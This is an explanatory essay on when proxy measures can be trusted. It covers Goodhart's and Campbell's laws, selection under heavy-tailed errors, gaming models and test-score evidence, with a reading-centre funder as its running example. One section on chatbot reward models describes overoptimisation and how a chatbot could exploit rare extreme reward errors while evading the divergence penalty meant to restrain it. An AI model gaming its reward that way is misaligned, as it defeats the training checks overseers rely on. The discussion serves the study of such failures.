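# When a proxy measure can be trusted: stakes, the cost of gaming, and cross-checks

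## What a proxy measure is and why it can stop tracking its goal

A proxy measure is an observable quantity that people use in place of something they care about but find hard or impossible to observe directly. Schools use test scores to measure learning. Central banks have set policy by the money supply because they could not see next year's inflation. Such measures often work well for years and then fail once somebody has a reason to push them up, and economists, psychologists and statisticians have tried to explain why. The problem is best known as Goodhart's law, in the form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

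The goal is what someone cares about but cannot observe directly or easily, and the proxy is the quantity they measure instead. Improvement means raising the proxy by advancing the goal, and gaming means raising the proxy without advancing the goal.

In a school arithmetic test, the goal is that children can do arithmetic and the proxy is their score. A teacher can raise scores by explaining fractions better, which is improvement, or by handing out the questions the day before, which is gaming. Drilling children on questions very like the real ones falls between the two, since some of the extra marks reflect new skill and some reflect familiarity with the format.

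English emergency departments had a target of seeing patients within four hours of admitting them, and the goal behind it was prompt care. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* summarises what the researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found. Managers clearly gamed the target when they kept patients waiting in ambulances until they were sure of seeing them within four hours, and when they put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. But hospitals also drafted in extra staff and cancelled scheduled operations during the measurement period. Emergency patients probably did wait less in that period, while patients elsewhere in the hospital lost their operations. Whether this counts as gaming depends on whether the government states its goal as quick treatment in one department for a few weeks or good care across the hospital all year.

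### What Goodhart and Campbell wrote

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, coined his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. The British authorities had adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971. In his conference paper, *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted as Goodhart, 1984), he described running it as troublesome and at times unhappy.

Goodhart later explained the background in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to help control inflation. Of the several ways to count money, each country picked the one that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the swings in property prices and interest rates would have weakened them somewhat anyway, but he noticed that they weakened most for the counts that central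 banks had targeted. This led him to remark that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and never expected people to use it seriously.

Goodhart observed that people subject to a target change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities want to report success, so they may also change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation when they notice it. Anyone who announces a target therefore has a motive not to inspect it too closely.

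Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, came to a similar view from evaluating social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) proposed two laws that he called pessimistic, "at least for the U.S. scene". The first is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The second is that the more they use it this way, the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor.

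Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a department solves, show how pressure to raise a measure can distort both the measure and the work it is meant to track. Some departments made the rate inaccurate by failing to record citizens' complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime. Prosecutors and police also undermined justice by offering a burglar a lighter sentence if he confessed to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

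Campbell also compared two statistics from Chicago. People trusted the census and suspected the vote counts, even though officials took far more precautions when counting votes. Campbell thought that they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while people had only recently begun using the census for political decisions. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and a contrast between two statistics in one city cannot establish a general law. But it makes it plausible that how a number is used affects whether it can be trusted at least as much as the precautions taken to protect it.

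Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's article on the auditing of British universities, later restated Goodhart's remark as the now-familiar sentence about measures and targets. Read literally, it means that every measure fails once it becomes a target, which is a stronger claim than Goodhart or Campbell made. Goodhart described a tendency, and Campbell wrote that an indicator is corrupted more the more it is used. Campbell thought the problem might be universal, and pointed to Soviet factories that made only their heaviest items when officials judged them by weight, but he did not write that every indicator fails.

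Campbell himself gave a counterexample to his law. He noted that the American cost-of-living index was already used regularly in political decisions, yet he listed it among the indicators that seemed relatively immune to distortion. He wanted researchers to study how such indicators stay sound and to copy their safeguards. A commentary from the Fordham Institute, an American education think tank, argues with some justification that opponents of school testing quote his law but leave out this constructive advice.

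*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also gives a mathematical reason to doubt the universal version of the law. It proves that the effect of optimizing a measure hard depends critically on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such gaps are common enough, further optimization can damage the goal, which the paper calls the strong form of the law. In the weak form, further optimization is useless but does no damage. The popular wording is therefore too sweeping, and the practical question is when it is false.

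### Four ways for the link to fail

"Goodhart's law" has become a label for several different problems. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four of them.

- Selecting on error, which they call regressional: anyone who picks the highest scores picks good luck along with real merit, so the winners are on average less good than they look. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
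- Leaving the range where the link held, or extremal: very high values of the proxy may arise in conditions unlike those in which anyone checked it. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for, so the readings become a poor guide to damage in the worst storms.
- Acting on a non-causal link, or causal: the proxy and the goal may rise together because some third thing raises both, and then pushing up the proxy leaves the goal where it was. Suppose that children in homes full of books read well mainly because their parents love reading. A charity that ships crates of books to other homes will raise the number of books and perhaps little else.
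- Gaming by others, or adversarial: people who gain from a high value find a way to produce it without producing the goal. In a famous story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

Several of these can happen at once, as they may have in Goodhart's own case. The central banks chose the measure of money with the steadiest record, and the best record out of several is usually partly due to luck. The measure would therefore probably have become somewhat less steady even if no bank or borrower had reacted to the target.

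*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the grouping's adversarial category is too broad to be of much use, and that selecting on error does not feel like anything the original law was about. The second objection is fair, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what was originally under discussion. But distinguishing gaming by others from the other categories is still useful to someone choosing a measure, because it requires different remedies.

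A coach can pick lucky players, a gauge can fail in a gale and a charity can misread the effect of books without anyone trying to deceive. The person using the proxy causes these failures by using it to choose or by trying to change it. Lowering the stakes (what the measured people gain or lose from decisions that use the proxy) will not take the luck out of a score, and neither will making the score harder to fake. Both remedies mainly reduce gaming by others, because most people will leave the number alone when they have little to gain or when faking it is hard.

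A cross-check, which is a second measure of the same goal, can help with all four problems. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, something that came top on one by luck will usually score closer to average on the other. A sturdier gauge would show that the first one misreads gales. A reading test would show the charity how little its crates had achieved, and a count of snakebites would have raised doubts about the tally of dead cobras.

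People disagree about how well using several measures works in practice. Campbell wrote only that he and many others assume several imperfect indicators will ease the problem, and he noted that Ridgeway doubted it. Manheim and Garrabrant remark in passing that several metrics together behave much like a single one. These doubts are well founded when one trick raises every measure at once. They are also reasonable when a manager starts to reward the cross-check, because it then becomes another target.

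### A funder and a hundred reading centres

Suppose a funder supports 100 centres that help children with reading. The funder's goal is real reading gains, but its staff cannot sit beside every child, so they see only a test score for each centre. The test score is the proxy. The funder might use the scores to decide which centres to expand, which to close or how much to pay each one.

Every failure on Manheim and Garrabrant's list can happen here. If the funder expands the ten centres with the highest scores, some of them will have had a lucky year. If the test is too easy for strong readers, the best centres will reach the top mark and their scores won't show further progress. If the high-scoring centres have quiet rooms because they are in richer neighbourhoods, a grant for quiet rooms elsewhere may not improve reading. Staff can also raise scores by teaching the answers to the test.

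In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose. Campbell reports that the contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test, and that an outside evaluator caught them. The contractors argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. By that definition, they had not gamed the measure, because the proxy and the goal were the same. A funder who writes the test score into a contract as the goal has no grounds to complain when contractors deliver it.

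Campbell also reports rumours of subtler tricks in programmes of this kind. Staff could give the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that the later gain looked large. They could also admit only the children with the lowest first scores. Some of those children will have had a bad day and would do better on a second test without any teaching, so the programme would appear to work. Staff who do this are gaming the measure by exploiting selection on error, which is one reason it can be hard to tell afterwards what went wrong.

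None of this led Campbell to call tests worthless. He thought that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators as long as teachers teach normally and aim at general competence. The score that a centre would get in those conditions, with nobody gaming it, is its natural level. The funder has to make sure that the natural level follows real reading gains, and then has to keep the reported score close to the natural level. That splits into six questions, which the funder should take in order, because a test that fails at the start is not worth the expense of guarding:

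1. Does the test score track real reading gains while nobody is gaming it?
2. How much do the centres stand to gain or lose by the score?
3. How costly is it for a centre to fake a higher score, and do some centres find it easier than others?
4. Which other measures would expose the faking, and could a centre fake those in the same way?
5. How heavily should decisions depend on each measure, how often should the funder audit, and what should happen to a centre when the measures disagree?
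6. Once all this is running, what would tell the funder that the score has stopped working?

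## Checking the link between proxy and goal before anyone games it

The funder should first find out whether a centre's natural level follows real gains in reading. A trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s provides the clearest case of a proxy that failed badly with nobody gaming it.

### Whether raising the proxy raises the goal

Some heart attack survivors have extra beats that start too early in the lower chambers of the heart, and these survivors are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did. The goal was survival, and the proxy was the number of extra beats on a portable heart monitor.

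According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators recruited 2,309 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. They gave these patients encainide, flecainide or moricizine, and in 1,727 of them a drug suppressed the extra beats. Only those 1,727 entered the main trial, where the investigators randomly assigned them an active drug or a placebo. So drug treatment had already improved the proxy in every patient who received a drug in the main trial.

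The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reports that in the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

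Nobody had falsified the counts of extra heartbeats. The most likely kind of explanation is that a drug can affect the risk of death in more than one way. It may lower the risk a little by suppressing extra beats but raise it a lot through another effect that the beat count doesn't measure. Statisticians call this result the surrogate paradox, where a surrogate is a proxy for a medical outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines the paradox as a case in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The charity that shipped crates of books at worst wasted its money, but the heart drugs left patients worse off than no treatment would have.

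A 2026 review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, objects that doctors applied the CAST result to many other heart conditions, such as diseases of the heart muscle, without direct evidence. The objection is sound, because evidence that a proxy works, or that it doesn't, covers the people and the treatment in the trial and may not apply to others.

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test: a surrogate must "capture" any relationship between the treatment and the true outcome. Once a doctor knows a patient's record on the surrogate, learning which treatment the patient had should not change the estimate of the risk. In symbols, λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S), where λ is the rate of deaths at time t, S is the patient's record on the surrogate up to then and Z is the treatment. *Informed decision-making*, a review of such methods,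 lists two further conditions: the surrogate must predict the outcome, and any treatment that affects the surrogate must also affect the outcome.

The extra beats fail this test. If they captured the drugs' whole effect, patients with equal beat counts would die at equal rates whether they took a drug or a placebo. But patients on the drugs died more than twice as often as those on placebo, even though they presumably had fewer extra beats, which should have lowered their risk. Among patients with equal counts, the difference in death rates would probably be even larger.

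Few proxies could meet Prentice's standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, because the surrogate has to account for all of the treatment's effect. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, also considers the criteria important in concept but of limited practical use. Researchers often apply a looser version. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, requires as one condition that the treatment's effect on disability stop being statistically significant after adjustment for relapses. This is a weak test on its own, since almost any effect can lose its significance in a small trial.

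Prentice's idea is still a good guide for the funder. Suppose some centres teach by phonics drills and others by reading stories aloud. The funder could pick a few hundred children across both kinds of centre, pay experienced teachers to read with each of them, and compare children who have the same test score. If the phonics children read worse than the story children at equal scores, the test overstates how well phonics children read relative to the others, and a funder who expands centres by score will spread drills but improve reading less than the scores suggest. This check is expensive because somebody has to measure the goal directly, but it needs only a sample, and collecting more test scores can't replace it.

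### How far into the top the funder picks

A test can track real reading gains and still mislead a funder who uses it to choose winners, because choosing high scores also selects for errors that inflate them. How much this matters depends on how selective the funder is and how the errors are distributed.

In the simplest case, real gains and test errors both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the correlation between score and real gain is 0.7, real gains account for about half of the variance in scores (0.7 squared, or 0.49). When both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, centres that score z have an average real gain of 0.7z.

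| Centres chosen | Average score | Average real gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.23 | 0.53 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.87 | 0.80 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.36 | 1.01 |

As the funder raises the cut-off, the winners' real gains fall further short of their scores, but the top 1% are still better on average than the top 10%. Within the top 1%, the correlation between score and real gain drops to about 0.29, so the score is a poor guide to which winner is best. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls the pattern benign when the correlation fades towards zero as the cut-off rises but the average goal keeps rising. It would be a mistake for the funder to drop the test because of the weak correlation among the winners.

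Errors that follow a bell curve do unusually little damage. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains why. Under a bell curve, extreme values become rare very quickly. Of the values at least four standard deviations above average, fewer than 1 in 100 are also at least five above. A very high score is therefore much more likely to combine some real gain with some error than to come from a huge amount of either alone. Each time the funder raises the cut-off, the survivors have a bit more error and a bit more real gain.

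Some quantities have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If errors have heavy tails and real gains do not, a very high score is far more likely to come from one huge error than from a good centre with moderate luck. If the cut-off is high enough, nearly every centre that passes does so because of its error, and its real gain is on average no better than that of a centre chosen at random.

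A clerk's typing mistake gives a crude version of this. Suppose there are 100 centres, with the same 0.7 correlation as before, and the clerk adds an extra zero to a random centre's score. A funder who expands the top ten gets that centre and nine good ones, and their average real gain is still about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. If the funder is more selective with the same data and expands only the top centre, it will be the one with the mistake, and its expected real gain is just the mean.

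The formal result appears in Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Write the score as V + X, where V is the goal and X the error, and let t be the cut-off. The theorem requires that:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite average;
- X is subexponential, which roughly means that when two errors add up to something enormous, one of them did nearly all the work;
- extreme values of V are rarer than extreme values of X by a wide enough margin: the chance that V exceeds t, multiplied by t to some power above 1, becomes negligible beside the chance that X does.

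Then, as t grows, the average of V among options that score above t returns to its average over all options. If instead the error has thin enough tails, like those of a bell curve, and the goal V has no upper limit, the average of V among those options provably rises without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out how soon the trouble might start when errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, and the goal has a maximum. Their rough rule is to select a share no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. A correlation of 0.9 would allow picking roughly the top half, and one of 0.99 would allow the top 14%. These numbers are only a rough warning, because the derivation assumes very small errors and one particular shape of distribution. But most test designers would be delighted with a correlation of 0.9, and under a bell curve it would justify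 picking the top 1%.

When goal and error are independent, selecting hard can waste effort but cannot do harm. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, Thomas and Kwa's follow-up, proves this. For any fixed error, passing the cut-off requires the goal to be above some level, and discarding values below that level cannot lower the goal's average. Since this is true for every value of the error, it is true overall.

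The weak point is the assumption that a proxy's error is independent of the goal. A reviewer who commented on Thomas and Kwa's post found this implausible, because people usually worry about proxies that work in ordinary conditions and fail in strange ones. For instance, smiling faces are ordinarily a sign of happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dolls. Thomas and Kwa agreed in the post that real goals and errors will not be independent.

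Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent and studied two cases. In one, both follow bell curves and may be correlated, and the goal varies more than the error. Raising the cut-off still improves the goal in this case, so the advice stays the same, but dependence changes the size of the gain. If the goal has variance v, the error has variance w and their covariance is c, each extra point on the cut-off adds about (v + c)/(v + w + 2c) points of the goal. With v at 1 and w at 0.5, the gain is 0.67 points when the two are independent, 0.62 when the covariance is 0.3 and 0.78 when it is −0.3.

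In their other case, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. For example, centres that barely teach might also keep the most chaotic records, so their scores contain the largest errors. The highest scores then come from the worst centres, and the average goal falls to its minimum as the cut-off rises, which they call strong Goodhart. If the smallest possible error is 1 and the cut-off is m, the average goal is about 1/m^(k−1), where a larger k means a thinner tail. At a cut-off of 30, the average is about 1/900 when k is 3 and 1/27,000 when k is 4, compared with 1 when there is no selection. So a thinner tail lowers the average more, the opposite of what the independent case suggests, because it makes a huge error so unlikely that only a centre with almost no real gain can produce one.

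Errors can spoil selection even when they are thin-tailed and average out to zero at every level of the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the test measures very good and very bad options exactly and is noisy only for those within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go to middling options with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average goal value of the selected options approaches zero as selection gets stronger. It actually approaches one standard deviation above the average, because the winners cluster near the top of the noisy range. Their point still holds, since stronger selection can't raise the average beyond that limit.

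A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows that a measure can correlate strongly with a goal overall and still pick a poor option. They drew 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and ranked them by a measure that underestimated how far users' tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the version it ranked highest had a true value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about practice, but it is enough to show that a funder should not stop at one correlation for all 100 centres. The money would be better spent sending teachers to the ten or so centres with the highest scores, since the funder is about to expand those.

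### Reward models as a test case

Chatbot developers have run into overselection in practice. People cannot rate every answer a chatbot gives, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, and then train the chatbot to get high predicted ratings. The predicted rating is a proxy for how much people would really value an answer. In work first released in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising too hard for this proxy made the answers worse by the true measure. Their finding became the standard example of overoptimisation.

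Kwa and colleagues later tested whether heavy tails caused the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. They had two small open reward models rate tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chatbot. Most of the rating distributions looked close to a bell curve, though one model's ratings of random text were ambiguous. They also searched for texts that would get extremely high ratings and found nothing extreme enough to matter. Thin tails should have prevented the decline if the errors were independent, so Kwa and colleagues think they were not. The features that make the reward model overrate an answer may be features that people dislike.

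That reading is plausible but not established. They concede that a better search might find heavy tails, and that the models in the earlier work may have had a different kind of error. Results from two small models are also weak evidence about the much larger systems in use now.

Kwa and colleagues' theorems show that one common safeguard can fail. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for straying from its original behaviour, hoping to keep its answers within the range where the reward model is accurate. If the reward model's errors have heavy tails, a chatbot could answer exactly as before nearly all the time and, very rarely, produce an answer with an extremely high rating. Its average rating would rise sharply and the penalty would stay close to zero, while the answers got no better. The researchers point out that training may never find such a strategy, but a small average change in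 behaviour still does not guarantee little overselection.

### What the proxy leaves out

A reading test might time how fast children read aloud but ignore whether they understand the words. In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about what happens when someone optimizes such a proxy as far as possible. The philosopher Sven Neth restates and criticises the theorem in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

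The theorem represents the world as a list of features, each a number with a minimum value. Every feature uses resources, and the total use has a limit. The proxy rises with the features it counts and leaves out the rest. If someone raises the proxy as high as the limit allows, every feature it leaves out ends at its minimum.

If a feature that the proxy ignores is above its minimum, cutting it slightly leaves the proxy unchanged and frees some of the budget. Using that budget to increase a feature that the proxy counts then raises the proxy. So the proxy can't be as high as possible while any ignored feature is above its minimum.

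This is less serious than it sounds, because driving a feature to its minimum is sometimes the right choice. In Neth's example, there are two features, x and y, the budget limits x + y to at most 5, and the true value is x + 2y. A proxy that counts only y drives x to zero, yet it reaches a true value of 10, the highest possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore added a condition called Compactness to separate the harmful cases. It requires that moving far enough in any one direction must eventually either lower true value below its starting level or break the budget. They showed that, under this condition, maximising the proxy can reduce true value by any amount, provided that some ignored feature can fall low enough.

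Neth's two objections both succeed. First, the proviso may be false, since ignored features often have a minimum that is not very low, and then the theorem does not predict harm. Second, the condition excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level. Neth shows this by mapping the true value in an example onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. Compactness then fails, although maximising the proxy still leads to the same bad state.

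He proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every affordable state where the true value is at its highest, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot reach the best state.
- Actual Balance: some ignored feature is above its minimum today, and every affordable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then ends below the starting point.

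Neth's main example, recast for a reading centre, shows the difference. Let x be reading speed, the only thing the test measures, and y be understanding. The true value is x + y. Neither x nor y can go below zero, and the centre can reach any combination with 2^x + 2^y no greater than 20, so each further point of speed or understanding takes twice as much effort as the one before. The true value is highest, at 6.64, when the centre splits its effort evenly and x and y are both 3.32.

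Suppose the centre starts with both at 3 and raises speed as far as it can, first by spending its spare budget and then by taking effort away from understanding.

| Speed (the proxy) | Understanding | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The children end up reading fast but understanding nothing, and the centre's true value falls by 1.75 to 4.25. Actual Balance holds here because no state the centre can reach without understanding is worth more than 4.25. If the centre had started with both at 2, its true value would have risen from 4 to 4.25, so a crude target can help a bad centre and harm a good one. Actual Balance fails for the weaker centre, but Minimal Balance holds from either start because the best state always includes understanding.

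Neth also measures the loss against the best possible state. Here that loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4 points, which is the most that better measurement could be worth. If finding out and pursuing the true value would reduce the value achieved by less than 2.4 points, the funder should do that instead of maximising speed.

Actual Balance is the more useful condition for the funder, partly because applying it doesn't require measuring understanding. Someone only has to judge whether a centre full of fast readers who understood nothing would be worse than the centre is now. That judgement is easy for most things that people care about but a test leaves out.

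The theorem deserves more caution than the conditions. It assumes that every feature the proxy ignores takes resources away from the features it measures. But if children who understand a story also read it faster, some time spent teaching understanding could raise test scores at least as much as the same time spent on speed, and a centre chasing speed would have reason to keep that teaching. The theorem also assumes that the centre can push every feature to its limit. Neth admits that lack of control may prevent the failure in practice, but he thinks it unwise to rely on that.

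As a remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest repeatedly changing the proxy so that it always counts the features that matter most and least at that moment. They prove that this leads to the best state under certain conditions. Neth replies that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on the true value, and anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Using several proxies at once, as some developers do with reward models, helps only with features that at least one of them measures.

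All of these results concern either the limit of an ever higher cut-off or the point where the proxy can rise no further. None of them gives a general rule for how soon the damage starts. In the speed example, nearly half of the possible rise in the proxy only does good, and the centre falls below its starting value only in the last fifth of the rise. A different centre might cut understanding before using its spare budget, and so lose value from the start. Neth accepts that a proxy may be fine for someone who does not push it too hard. He recommends stopping when things get worse, but this requires someone who can tell when that happens. In the funder's case, the centres push the proxy, and how hard they push depends largely on what they stand to gain.

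## Judging the stakes attached to the measure

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) gives a simple economic model of how much people fake a measure when a better result brings them a reward. With small changes, the funder can use it to work out how much of the variation in scores still reflects real differences between centres and how much reflects their skill at faking.

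### How much a centre will fake

Each centre in the model has a natural level, η, and a gaming ability, γ, which is how readily it can raise its score without teaching any better. In their slides, Frankel and Kartik (2020) include skill at manipulation, private gain from a better result, and willingness to cheat in gaming ability. So a centre may have a high γ because its manager used to write test questions, or because its staff are more willing to cheat.

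The funder uses the score, x, to set something the centres want, such as a grant. The grant is y = βx + β₀, where β₀ is a fixed amount and the weight, β, is the extra grant per point. The stakes, s, are how much the centre values each unit of grant. Faking b points takes b²/(2mγ) in money, effort and worry. The manipulability, m, is the same for every centre and is large when the test is easy to fake.

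Because the cost depends on the square of b, each faked point adds more to it than the one before. Handing round last year's paper takes a minute and may add a point or two. Adding ten more may mean correcting the children's answers after they have gone home, which takes an evening and could end someone's career.

One more faked point is worth sβ to the centre. If it has already faked b points, the next one costs b/(mγ). The centre keeps going until the two are equal, which happens at b = smβγ, and so the funder sees

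x = η + s·m·β·γ

Frankel and Kartik write this without the s, because their m can stand for manipulability or for stakes depending on how one reads the model. Splitting it in two leaves the algebra alone. The three quantities appear only as a product, so halving the stakes reduces gaming exactly as much as halving the weight or making the test twice as costly to fake. (Halving the weight has a drawback of its own, because the funder then makes less use of whatever the score does tell it.)

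Suppose m and β are both 1. Elm Street has a natural level of 1 and a gaming ability of 0.5. Harbour Road is a worse centre, with a natural level of 0.5, but its gaming ability is 2. At stakes of 0.25, Elm Street scores 1.125 and Harbour Road scores 1, which is the right order. Once the stakes pass one third, Harbour Road scores higher. At stakes of 1, the scores are 1.5 and 2.5, and the funder expands the worse centre.

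### What gaming does to a ranking

For all 100 centres, suppose that natural level and gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to each other. Scores then have a variance of 1 + (smβ)², of which only the 1 comes from natural levels. The informativeness of the score, written R², is the share of its variation that reflects natural levels:

R² = 1/(1 + (smβ)²)

With m and β still at 1, the stakes alone determine the result. The last column below gives the average natural level of the ten highest-scoring centres, with the added assumption of bell-curve distributions.

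| Stakes | Informativeness (R²) | Natural level of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

Low stakes do very little harm. Raising the stakes from 0 to 0.25 barely reduces informativeness, while raising them from 0.5 to 1 reduces it by 30 points. At a stake of 1, centres differ as much in how far they fake as in how good they are. A funder can't look up its own stake in its accounts, so the table is more useful for showing the general pattern than for calculating the effect in a particular case. Even at stakes of 2, though, the top ten are well above average, and a funder choosing by score does much better than one choosing at random.

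The damage in the table comes entirely from differences in gaming ability. If every centre had a γ of 3, then at stakes of 1 every score would rise by 3 and the ranking would stay correct. Frankel and Kartik likewise find that if gaming ability didn't vary, the score would fully reveal the natural level, however heavy the weight. A funder that only wants to find the ten best centres can therefore tolerate a lot of gaming, as long as every centre does it equally. But a funder that pays by the point would overpay, and one that reported the rise in average scores as progress would be wrong.

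Informativeness also depends on whether the good centres are the ones that game. At stakes of 1, a correlation of 0.5 between natural level and gaming ability raises informativeness from 0.50 to 0.75, because most of the centres that game their way up deserved to be near the top anyway. A correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 0.25. If the stakes then rise to 2, the score gives the funder no information, and beyond that a higher score is a sign of a worse centre. Frankel and Kartik suggest that the correlation is probably positive among college applicants, since better-off families give their children both better schooling and more help with the test. It may be negative among online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on the product.

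Frankel and Kartik call their model deliberately stylised. One simplification is that almost nothing deters a centre from faking the first point, so every centre cheats a little as soon as the score matters at all. Real staff often have scruples that a small reward won't overcome but a large one might. If so, real scores would hold up better than the table suggests at low stakes, but deteriorate faster as the stakes rose. This somewhat strengthens the case for keeping stakes low.

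### Adding up the stakes

The funder is rarely the only one looking at the scores. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), the more general paper behind the model, shows that revealing people's actions to more observers can make the information worse for those who already had it. This is because a centre decides how much to fake by adding up everything a higher score will bring, whoever provides it, so s·β in the formula becomes a sum over all the users of the score.

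Suppose the funder attaches stakes of 0.5 to the measure, which gives an informativeness of 0.80. A local newspaper then starts printing a league table, and parents' reactions to it add 0.5 to the centres' stakes, so informativeness falls to 0.50. The council then begins using the table to decide which centres get free premises. This adds another 1, and informativeness falls to 0.20, although the funder has changed nothing and may not know about the premises.

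Because the stakes come from several places, the funder also has limited power to reduce them. If it halves its stakes at this point, the total drops from 2 to 1.75, and informativeness recovers only to 0.25. If it stops using the scores altogether, the total is still 1.5, and informativeness is 0.31 for the newspaper and the council, which still use them. Persuading the newspaper to drop the league table would raise informativeness by as much as the funder giving up the scores.

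Despite this drawback, publishing the scores may still be justified. Parents who read the league table knew nothing about the centres before, and a score with an informativeness of 0.50 is much better than nothing. But the funder should weigh the drawback when deciding whether to publish, and should ask who else is likely to use the numbers later.

It should also look at how the stakes fall on each centre, since few grants rise in a straight line with the score. Suppose the funder gives £100,000 to each of the ten best centres and nothing to the rest. If two points separate tenth place from eleventh, each of those points is worth £50,000 to the centre that just misses out. For a centre in sixtieth place, an extra point is worth roughly nothing. If the grant instead rose steadily from zero to £100,000 over a 40-point range, each point would be worth £2,500 to every centre. All-or-nothing rewards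 therefore put the most pressure on centres near the cutoff, which are the ones the funder most needs to tell apart, and scores can bunch visibly just above the line.

### Rewarded tests compared with unrewarded ones

Once schools are rewarded for their test scores, nobody can observe what they would have scored without the rewards, so researchers check whether the same gains appear on an unrewarded test of the same subject.

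In the 1990s, Kentucky introduced a high-stakes test for schools, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). According to Education Week (1998), teachers stood to share millions of dollars in bonuses if scores rose, and schools faced sanctions such as outside intervention if scores did not. White (1997), in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, reported gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, with the largest in reading and mathematics.

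Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, found that teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron then examined whether the gains were real in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). Later RAND work cites it among the studies that found inflated scores or unwanted test preparation. Some of the gains would have happened without bonuses, because scores on any new test tend to rise as people get used to the format.

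But Kentucky's children also improved on a test that had no rewards attached. Its fourth-graders did better in reading in 1998 than in 1994 on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils across the United States. Critics suspected that the state had inflated the result by leaving out more children with disabilities. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reported that a researcher had checked this against similar children's scores on the state's own reading test and concluded that the gain was as large as first thought. The Kentucky evidence therefore suggests that the early gains owed a lot to practice, but that there was also some real improvement in reading by 1998.

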